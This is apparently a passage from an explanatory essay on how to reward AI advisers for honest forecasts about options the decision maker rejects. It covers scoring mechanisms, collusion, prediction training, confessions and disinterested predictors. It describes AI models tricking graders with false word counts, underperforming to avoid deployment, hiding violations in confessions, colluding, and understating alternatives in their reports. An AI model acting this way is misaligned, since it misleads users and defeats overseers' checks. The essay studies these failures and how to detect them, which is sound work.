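These results support the randomised version of joint scoring more than the deterministic one. The simulated decision maker gave every action some chance of being chosen, so the model could not settle on forecasts that nobody tested. The results still held when Hudson limited the choice to actions with above-median expected utility. They also held with averaged forecasts, with the Brier score and with more than two forecasts.

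It is unclear whether training like this would carry over to a large language model. In a forum discussion, Hudson doubted that a model trained only on events its predictions can't affect would learn the right incentives for events they can affect. Hudson suggests that pre-training include practice cases in which the model's forecasts influence simple AI decision makers. But a model trained this way might still steer decisions in cases that don't resemble the practice ones.

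### How much better are two advisers than one?

Oesterheld thinks adding a second adviser helps only a little, because a single adviser can already have a strict incentive to report the best option and its expected utility. With two advisers who have the same information, the decision maker also gets an honest forecast of everything that might happen if they take that option.

Oesterheld also points out that the developer could get the same result by dividing the work between two advisers. One recommends an option and gets a share of the resulting utility. The other forecasts what will happen if the decision maker follows that recommendation, and gets an ordinary proper score. This works even if the advisers hold different beliefs, but joint scoring might not work in that case.

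Hudson's main argument for joint scoring is that nobody has to specify the decision maker's utility. Oesterheld replies that rewarding a recommendation only requires somebody to rate the one outcome that happened. Joint scoring requires the decision maker to compare whole forecasts for many options, which is harder and gives the advisers more chances to exploit human errors of judgement.

Oesterheld grants joint scoring one clear advantage. It works for a wider range of preferences because it only requires a consistent ranking of the forecasts. Unlike any reward for a single expert, it can work for the landlord who would rather toss a coin for the spare heater.

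Neither approach gives a strict incentive for honesty about options the decision maker will certainly reject. Hudson found that joint scoring can make a decision market work if the traders are paired off, for example when a company is choosing between solar and wind power. But Hudson also questioned why anyone would run a market instead of asking two experts.

### Leaving out what matters

Even honest forecasts can mislead if they leave out important details, and no score can give a single adviser a strict incentive to include them. Hudson and colleagues show that a second adviser can supply that incentive. In their *second-opinion mechanism*, the first adviser decides how finely to describe the possible outcomes, and the second may add more detail. Let S₁ be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how simple the first description is, and S₂ the same for the final one. The first adviser earns

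2S₁ − S₂

and pays the second adviser 4 if the added detail changes the decision. The second adviser earns the opposite amount.

In the software example, merging minor and major failures made the new system look better than the old one. Suppose a description with n categories has a simplicity of 1 − n/4.

| First adviser's categories | Second adviser's best reply | First adviser's reward |
|---|---|---|
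| Exceeds target, meets target, failure | Split failures into minor and major, which changes the decision | −3.5 |
| Reaches target, minor failure, major failure | Add nothing | 0.25 |
| All four original categories | Add nothing | 0 |

The first adviser therefore does best if it merges the two good outcomes, which doesn't affect the decision, and keeps the two kinds of failure separate. In general, it gives the simplest description that no further detail could overturn.

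That can require more detail than the right decision needs. Suppose the first adviser reports only the chance of a major failure. The decision maker then values the old system at 7.6 and the new one at 6.4, and correctly keeps the old one. But the second adviser could separate "exceeds target" from the other outcomes and leave "meets target" merged with "minor failure". This would change the values to 6.8 for the old system and 6.95 for the new one, so the decision maker would switch to the new system. The first adviser would then be penalized, even though its report had led to the right choice.

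The *rebuttal mechanism* lets the first adviser respond with more detail. If this restores the original decision, the second adviser pays a penalty instead of collecting one. The first adviser then does best by giving the simplest description that leads to the same decision as full information. In the software example, that description is empty. With no information, the decision maker values both systems at 6 and keeps the old one by default, which happens to be right. The rebuttal mechanism can therefore lead to the right decision even when the decision maker learns nothing about the alternative.

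Both mechanisms compare decisions without checking any outcomes, and both rely on the underlying probabilities being reported honestly. Hudson and colleagues remove that requirement by combining the second-opinion mechanism with joint scoring. As before, the combination secures strict honesty about the chosen option but only weak honesty about the others.

### Thirty-five pixels and a handful of tests

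Hudson and colleagues tested the second-opinion idea by having one model play all the roles in turn. In the first experiment, the model saw a handwritten digit and chose which of its 784 pixels to reveal to a judge, a separate network that had to identify the digit. The model was rewarded for revealing fewer pixels, but penalized if revealing more would have changed the judge's output. After training, it revealed 34.9 pixels on average, and the judge was right 98.6% of the time. When the model had to choose a single set of pixels to use for two digits at once, it revealed an average of 54.3.

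However, the model hadn't reached the equilibrium. In a separate check, the researchers looked for up to 32 extra pixels that would shift the judge's probabilities by at least 0.25, and compared the judge's view of the selected pixels with its view of the whole image. Only 40.7% of the selections passed both tests. Stricter training raised this to 90.6%, but the average selection grew from 31.4 pixels to 71.5. For pairs of digits, the share was 17.9% before the stricter training. The judge usually named the right digit, but what the model left out could still have misled a decision maker who relied on the judge's confidence.

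In the second experiment, a language model proposed tests to help a judge decide which of two short programs was better. When asked simply for tests, Claude Opus 5 wrote nearly 14 on average. Strongly worded requests for brevity cut this to just under two, but the judge then made more mistakes. Prompts that told the model to act as if it were playing the second-opinion or rebuttal game did better than the ordinary prompts on both the number of tests and the judge's accuracy. With one version of the rebuttal prompt, the model wrote 2.5 tests on average and the judge was right 86% of the time.

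The researchers then trained eight open models on the second-opinion reward. The table shows how many tests each model proposed, and how often its judge was right when one program was clearly better. (The sizes are in billions of parameters.)

| Model | Tests before | Tests after | Judge right before | Judge right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2, 3B | 3.98 | 4.98 | 85.6% | 77.7% |
| Granite 4.2, 8B | 5.16 | 2.48 | 94.8% | 88.6% |
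| Granite 4.2, 30B | 4.02 | 3.32 | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| Nemotron 3, 30B | 4.08 | 1.80 | 94.0% | 85.3% |
| Nemotron 3, 120B | 3.39 | 3.58 | 93.1% | 94.6% |
| Nemotron 3, 550B | 3.23 | 3.07 | 95.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen 3.6, 35B | 4.12 | 2.26 | 94.0% | 89.9% |
| Qwen 3.8, 27B | 3.47 | 2.63 | 94.5% | 92.6% |

Three models didn't improve. The smallest proposed more tests after training and its judge did worse, while the two largest barely changed. Hudson and colleagues suggest that the smallest model couldn't learn the game and that the largest could already play it from the instructions alone.

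The paper describes accuracy as nearly flat, and only the fall for the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron was statistically significant. But accuracy fell for seven of the eight models, so some of the shorter lists probably left out useful tests. The experiment also avoids the hardest part of the problem, because the judge saw how both programs did on every test, whereas the homeowner with the boiler would see the result of only one repair.

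### When the advisers know different things

Joint scoring can fail badly if one adviser is mistaken. Suppose B's chance of success is 0.25, which the first adviser estimates correctly, but the second estimates 0.6. The decision maker follows the more favourable forecast and takes B, which halves the chance of success. The first adviser can't prevent this by reporting honestly, and it has no incentive to prevent it because its expected gain from the second adviser's mistake is 0.12.

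If both advisers reported what they believed, the average forecast for B would be 0.425 and the decision maker would take A. But then the first adviser couldn't gain from its rival's error about B. If it expects its rival to report 0.6, it can report 0.41 for B, which raises the average to just over 0.5. The decision maker then takes B, and the first adviser expects to gain about 0.10. Unequal information therefore restores the incentive to steer the decision, this time towards the option the rival understands least.

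Hudson acknowledges that the theorems assume equal information, but considers this less of a problem when both forecasts come from the same model. The experiments with slightly different forecasts didn't produce dishonesty. But two copies of a model also share its biases. If earlier training taught the model to dismiss alternatives, both copies may report 0.05 for B, and neither gains by correcting that number.

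Competition can also fail to keep an adviser honest if the adviser has an outside stake. An adviser that gains 0.2 from the sale of B's parts can report 0.51 for B, expect to lose about 0.07 to its rival, and still gain overall. As with a single adviser, multiplying the scores by ten would make the expected loss larger than the gain.

### Collusion

Two advisers can't increase their combined reward by colluding, because their rewards always sum to zero. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) notes that this holds for any strictly proper score. In larger groups, however, some advisers can team up to take money from the rest whenever the team's members disagree, as Chun and Shachter (2012) proved in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*.

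Suppose that three advisers forecast whether repair A will work, and that two of them believe its chance of success is 0.4 and 0.6. If both report 0.5, their combined Brier loss is 0.50 whether or not the repair works, compared with 0.52 if they report honestly. Under joint scoring, the pair therefore gains 0.01 at the third adviser's expense. If their beliefs were 0.2 and 0.8, the gain would be nine times as large. The decision maker sees two matching forecasts and doesn't learn that the advisers disagree. This trick doesn't arise when all the advisers share the same beliefs, as Hudson's theorems assume.

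Neyman and Roughgarden found a formula that prevents such guaranteed gains in groups of any size. Each of the m experts receives their own quadratic score, minus (m − 1)² times the score of the others' average forecast, plus a constant α times the average probability the others gave to what happened. A team could still collude to raise its expected reward. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) presents two mechanisms that also prevent this.

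But Neyman and Roughgarden's formula is for events that the forecasts can't influence, and using it for decisions brings back the incentive to steer. With three advisers, two possible outcomes and α = 16, the smallest positive value their theorem allows, an honest adviser expects to score 6.5 when the decision maker takes A. If it reports 0.51 for B while the others stay honest, a decision maker who goes by the more favourable forecast takes B, and the adviser expects to score about 8.0. A developer who wants to prevent both steering and this kind of collusion can use exactly two advisers, because the two goals don't conflict in that case.

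## Can separate prediction training supply the missing incentive?

A developer can also leave the reward for the recommendation alone and train the model's predictions separately. An *auxiliary prediction objective* is an additional training goal that scores predictions against known outcomes. For boiler repairs, the training could work like this:

1. The developer collects past cases, each with the boiler's symptoms, the repair somebody tried and the result.
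2. The model sees the symptoms and the repair, states the chance that the repair worked, and gets a Brier score.
3. In a separate exercise, the model recommends repairs and gets a reward when the recommended repair works.
4. The developer never adds the prediction score to the reward for the recommendation, or the reward to the prediction score.
5. When a homeowner asks for advice, the model recommends one repair and predicts the result of every repair it considered.

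This removes the incentive to steer, because in the recorded cases somebody chose the repair before the model made any forecast.

Separate prediction training also gives the model a reason to be accurate about B. Nobody will score its forecast for B in today's case, but people tried B in other cases. If the true chance is 0.25 and the model predicts 0.05 whenever it sees these symptoms, it loses an average of 0.04 per recorded trial of B. But a model that predicted 0.25 in recorded cases and 0.05 whenever it was about to recommend A would score as well as an honest one. An accurate forecast in today's case therefore depends on the model carrying over what it learned from the scored cases to the unscored ones.

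### A separate predictor

The cleanest way to separate the two goals is to use two networks. In reinforcement learning, the *policy* picks actions, and a *critic* predicts how much reward an action will lead to. *Digi-Q* (2025) describes a critic for agents that operate Android phones. The researchers adapted a model that reads text and images to make its internal features useful for judging actions, then trained the critic on recorded interactions. The policy proposed several actions at a time and learned from the ones the critic rated highest. The critic's predictions therefore influenced the policy, but the critic received no reward when the policy succeeded.

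Critics are unreliable about actions that are missing from the records. Some of their estimates are too high and others too low, and a policy that selects the highest estimate favors the ones that are too high. Suppose ten untested repairs each have a 0.25 chance of working, and the critic's estimates range from 0.05 to 0.45. The policy will recommend the repair estimated at 0.45.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a common remedy. It adds a penalty that lowers the critic's values for a broad range of actions and a second term that raises them for recorded actions. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers often give this adjustment a weight between 1 and 10. Recorded outcomes keep the values of tested actions from shifting much, so the penalty mostly lowers the values of untested actions.

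This makes the policy's choices safer, but it biases the critic against untried options. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of the field, notes that the method tends to underestimate values too much. A homeowner who saw a value of 0.05 for cleaning the heat exchanger couldn't tell whether cleaning rarely works or the records contain no cleanings. A developer who wants to show these numbers to users could train another critic without the penalty. Its estimates for untested repairs would still be unreliable, but training wouldn't systematically lower them.

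### One network that chooses and predicts

A single network can learn both to predict the results of actions and to choose between them. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with recordings of experts using websites, software tools and simulated environments. At each step, the model proposed alternatives to the expert's action, and the researchers carried them out and recorded what happened. The model learned first to predict the result of each action and then to copy the experts. An agent that books flights, for example, might learn to predict the error message that follows an invalid date.

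In a second method, they showed the model the results of the expert's action and of an alternative, asked it to explain why the expert's action was better, and trained it to write such explanations before acting. The table gives success rates for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Copying experts only | Predicting results first | Explaining the expert's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
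| Science experiments | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Travel planning | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Online shopping | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| General web tasks | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The largest gain from learning to predict came in online shopping, where a model with 3 billion parameters improved from 41.8% to 60.2%. Learning what the alternatives lead to worked better than learning only to avoid them. When Zhang and colleagues trained the larger model to prefer the expert's action to each alternative, without showing it what any action led to, it reached 53.1% in online shopping before the training collapsed.

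The prediction method looks safer for honesty than the explanations. The explanations draw on real results, but the instructions assume that the expert chose better. Zhang and colleagues found that comparing many alternatives brought diminishing returns, partly because some of the alternatives would also have succeeded. In those cases, the model was being trained to argue against a good option.

The experiments measured task success, so they don't show whether the models would describe rejected actions honestly, or whether their predictions stayed accurate while they learned to copy the experts. Prediction and copying use the same weights, so training on one can change the other. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models trained with human feedback predicted text less well than the models they started from, and that retraining them on prediction didn't fully restore the ability. A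 developer may therefore need to keep training the model on prediction throughout reinforcement learning. A separate simulator avoids this interference, but *Internalizing the Future* (2026) points out that it can require more computation and may not match the policy it's used with.

### A statement made after the answer

The developer can also ask the model for a second statement after it answers, and reward that statement only for honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, this way. In the second statement, called a *confession*, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that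 cheated can therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn another for admitting what it did.

OpenAI tested the model in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The denominator includes cases in which the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

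The reward model can be wrong about what the adviser did, so the adviser might learn to deceive it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually easier than deceiving. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating earns more reward on the task, on average. In the confession, however, the model can point to the code that tricked the grader. If the judge accepts this evidence more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average than a second trick that works half the time.

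An experiment with a weak judge supports this. A model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and the same judge scored its answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts after its sentences. Its confessions still became more accurate, until it was admitting nearly all of its failures.

The argument is weaker for claims about rejected options. If the model reasons that B works one time in four and then tells the homeowner that B almost never works, it can use its confession to point out the contradiction. If it never wrote down an estimate, the judge has nothing to check the claim against. Suppose the judge has a 2% chance of noticing that the model dismissed B unfairly, and a 10% chance of misunderstanding an admission and penalizing it. If the two penalties are equal, the model does better by not admitting it.

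Barak and colleagues also note that a model might confess honestly when the developer asks about something but not disclose what nobody thought to ask about. So the developer would have to ask for an estimate for each rejected option. Models may also admit what they did more readily than why they did it. In a test where scoring above a threshold would have stopped their deployment, many admitted giving wrong answers but not that they did so to stay below it.

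Confessions and answers come from the same weights. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates them by training honest reporting into an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that the developer switches on only after the model has answered, so training the adapter can't change the answer. The paper also cites a finding that models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions became more likely to admit hidden goals. This is encouraging because a developer could train honesty on questions with known answers and hope it carries over to honesty about rejected options.

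### Learning from the cases in which somebody tried B

People who try a repair usually have a reason to expect it to work, and this can distort the records. Suppose a quarter of all boilers have visible limescale. Cleaning the heat exchanger works in 70% of those boilers and in 10% of the rest, so its overall success rate is

0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25

Suppose also that technicians clean the exchanger only when they see limescale, but don't record the limescale. In 1,000 cases, they cleaned 250 exchangers, and 175 of those cleanings worked. A predictor trained on these records will forecast a 0.7 chance of success for cleaning. If A works half the time, a decision maker who always takes the option with the higher forecast will now choose cleaning (B) for every boiler, and the success rate will fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

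The forecast of 0.7 is honest, since it is what the predictor learned. Testing it on records the developer set aside won't reveal the mistake, because about 70% of those cleanings worked too. The expected Brier loss on those records is 0.21. Across all boilers, it would be 0.1875 + (0.7 − 0.25)², or 0.39.

Recording the limescale solves only part of the problem. The predictor can then learn 0.7 for boilers with limescale, but it has no data on cleaning the others. Any forecast for those boilers gets the same score, so the indifference returns in the cases where technicians rejected B. The model might carry over the 0.7, or it might predict a lower figure because cleaning a clean exchanger achieves little. Only trials of cleaning on boilers without limescale would show which forecast is more accurate, and those require deliberate exploration.

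The records can also make cleaning look worse than it is. If technicians clean the exchanger only after everything else has failed, most of the recorded cleanings will be on difficult boilers.

### Scoring forecasts against a substitute

A developer can avoid this selection by scoring every option against a standard that doesn't depend on which one is chosen. In software, the developer can often return to the same state and try each action. For a physical boiler, a simulator could estimate the result of each repair, but the model would then learn to predict the simulator's estimates, just as an adviser scored by a judge learns to predict the judge's opinions.

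Della Penna points out that a measurement taken before the adviser reports can also be the substitute. As with the pressure gauge, the advice can't change the reading, so ordinary scoring works whichever option the decision maker later picks. Wang and Pfeiffer use the same idea in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023). Their decision maker has some private information about how one of the actions would turn out and uses it to score the forecasts. The decision maker can then always take the option that looks best, without random trials.

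For example, a technician could measure the flow through the heat exchanger and keep the result secret until the adviser has reported. Suppose the flow is low in 80% of the boilers that cleaning would fix and in 20% of the others. If B's chance of success is b, the chance of a low reading is

0.8b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.2 + 0.6b

The developer uses this formula to turn the adviser's report for B into a forecast of the reading, then computes the forecast's Brier score. An honest report of 0.25 becomes a forecast of 0.35, and a false report of 0.05 becomes 0.23. The false report raises the adviser's expected loss by 0.12², or about 0.014, whereas the increase would be 0.04 if somebody tried B. The incentive to be honest is weaker but still strict, and it doesn't require anyone to clean the exchanger.

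The method fails if the measurement is a poor guide to whether the repair would work. Suppose this boiler is an old model, for which the flow is also low in 40% of the cases that cleaning wouldn't fix. The true chance of a low reading is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 0.5. The formula produces that forecast when the adviser reports 0.5 for B, so an adviser who knows about the old model gets the best score by doubling its true estimate of 0.25. Della Penna lists this kind of mismatch among the characteristic risks of proxies. Somebody would have to clean the exchangers of some old boilers, including ones with normal flow, to detect it.

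### A predictor with no stake in the decision

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a model that only predicts. They call it *disinterested* because training doesn't reward or penalize it for the effects of its predictions. It learns from a fixed set of records, and its developers may not use anything that happens after deployment to adjust it, or even to choose between two versions of it. If a low forecast for B leads a homeowner to buy a new sensor, that purchase has no effect on the predictor's training.

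A predictor that learned to imitate people might still imitate their motives. For example, a company that sells sensors might claim in a leaflet that cleaning heat exchangers is a waste of money. Bengio and colleagues would record only that the company claimed this, and have the predictor estimate separately whether it is true. The predictor could then explain the claim by the company's interest in selling sensors, instead of learning to dismiss cleaning too.

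They also prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a million and training could make it at most a hundred times larger, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both numbers are small but don't measure them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary from the nonprofit behind the work, calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions and says the team has proposed experiments to test those assumptions.

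This theorem offers little protection against a false report about a rejected repair. It concerns harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, but one moderately wrong forecast is enough to make a homeowner overlook B. It also does not cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data.

The paper also argues that, with enough computing power, the predictor's forecasts should approach those of an ideal reasoner with the same data. That reasoner would consider how the facts came to be recorded, so it wouldn't assume that the 70% success rate applied to every boiler. But the records would look the same whether cleaning worked in 10% or 70% of the boilers without limescale, so even an ideal reasoner would have to rely on its other knowledge and starting assumptions.

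A developer also cannot get these guarantees by adding a prediction objective to an existing chatbot. Bengio and colleagues would not build their predictor from a pre-trained language model. They specify how it should separate claims from facts but do not give a finished algorithm.

### Predictions that influence what happens

A prediction can change the outcome that the developer scores it against. In an example from Della Penna, an event has a 0.5 chance of happening if the adviser forecasts 0.5, but a higher forecast makes it more likely. If a forecast of 0.6 raises the chance to 0.6, the adviser's expected Brier loss falls from 0.25 to 0.24. A model trained on such outcomes could learn to make forecasts that come true.

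Bengio and colleagues' design avoids this by training each predictor only on outcomes that its own forecasts couldn't have affected. Some forecasts can still be self-fulfilling when people use them. If technicians clean carefully after a forecast of 0.7 and carelessly after a forecast of 0.1, either forecast could prove correct. The design uses separate code to choose between such forecasts by criteria people can inspect.

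But forecasts also influence which outcomes are recorded later. If one predictor gives B a 0.7 chance, homeowners try B, and the next predictor learns from the failures to lower its estimate. If the first predictor instead gives B a 0.05 chance, homeowners stop trying it, so the new records contain nothing to correct the mistake. Over several rounds of training, forecasts that are too high tend to get corrected while those that are too low persist, even though training never rewarded a predictor for underestimating an option.

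### When a model predicts one thing and reports another

Success on recorded cases doesn't guarantee that a model will predict well, or honestly, in other cases. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that if we know only that a model learned to predict, its behaviour in unfamiliar situations could be arbitrary. Even in familiar situations, the model predicts what the records will show, which may not be what the user wants to know. If technicians mark a repair as successful whenever the boiler is running as they leave, the model learns how often boilers run at that moment. It may also have learned that many of those boilers fail again within a week, but its training doesn't reward it for reporting this.

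Getting a model to report what it has worked out internally is called *eliciting latent knowledge*. Bengio and colleagues address part of this problem by having the model explain its forecasts in plain statements and estimate the probability of each one. A convincing explanation that doesn't support the forecast should then worsen the training score. They acknowledge that this does "not fully" resolve the problem, because a model may have internal beliefs that it can't express in such statements.

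An adviser with an auxiliary prediction objective can have a simpler version of the problem. It might give B a 0.25 chance in its prediction output while telling the homeowner in its text that B would almost certainly fail. The Brier score trains the prediction and raters reward the text, but nothing rewards agreement between them. A developer could add a reward for agreement, but would have to hold the prediction fixed while training the text to match it. Otherwise, training might lower the prediction to match the text.

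To test for such a gap, a developer needs a setting where every option can be run, such as the websites Zhang and colleagues used. The developer trains the adviser with a chosen-option reward and then gives it new cases. Whenever the adviser rejects B, the developer compares the adviser's internal prediction for B with the probability in its report, then runs B to see what happens.

| Internal prediction for B | Written report | How often B works | Likely explanation |
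|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% | The adviser is accurate and honest |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 25% | The adviser has the right estimate but misreports it |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 25% | The adviser is mistaken, with no sign of misreporting |

In the second case, about 75 trials of B would be enough for the difference between the two Brier scores to reach twice its standard error. The developer should then repeat the test on the same cases but tell the adviser that the homeowner has already decided to try B. If the written probability rises and the internal prediction doesn't, the adviser was understating B's chances because it had rejected B.

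Asking a model whether it understates the alternatives wouldn't work as well. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how models said they would behave in described situations with how they did behave. The correlation was only 0.04 for direct questions and 0.22 when the models compared two situations, and they tended to understate their harmful behaviour. Models can also confess falsely. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to four traits it hadn't been trained to have on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. A developer who relies on confessions therefore needs to know how often the same model confesses when it has done nothing wrong.

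Internal predictions can also mislead, because a prediction output trained on recorded outcomes may pick up information that the network never uses when it recommends a repair or writes its report. To check, researchers could change the internal signal for B and see whether the recommendation changes. If raising the internal prediction from 0.25 to 0.6 makes the adviser recommend B, the adviser is using that prediction to choose, and a written report of 0.05 misstates it.
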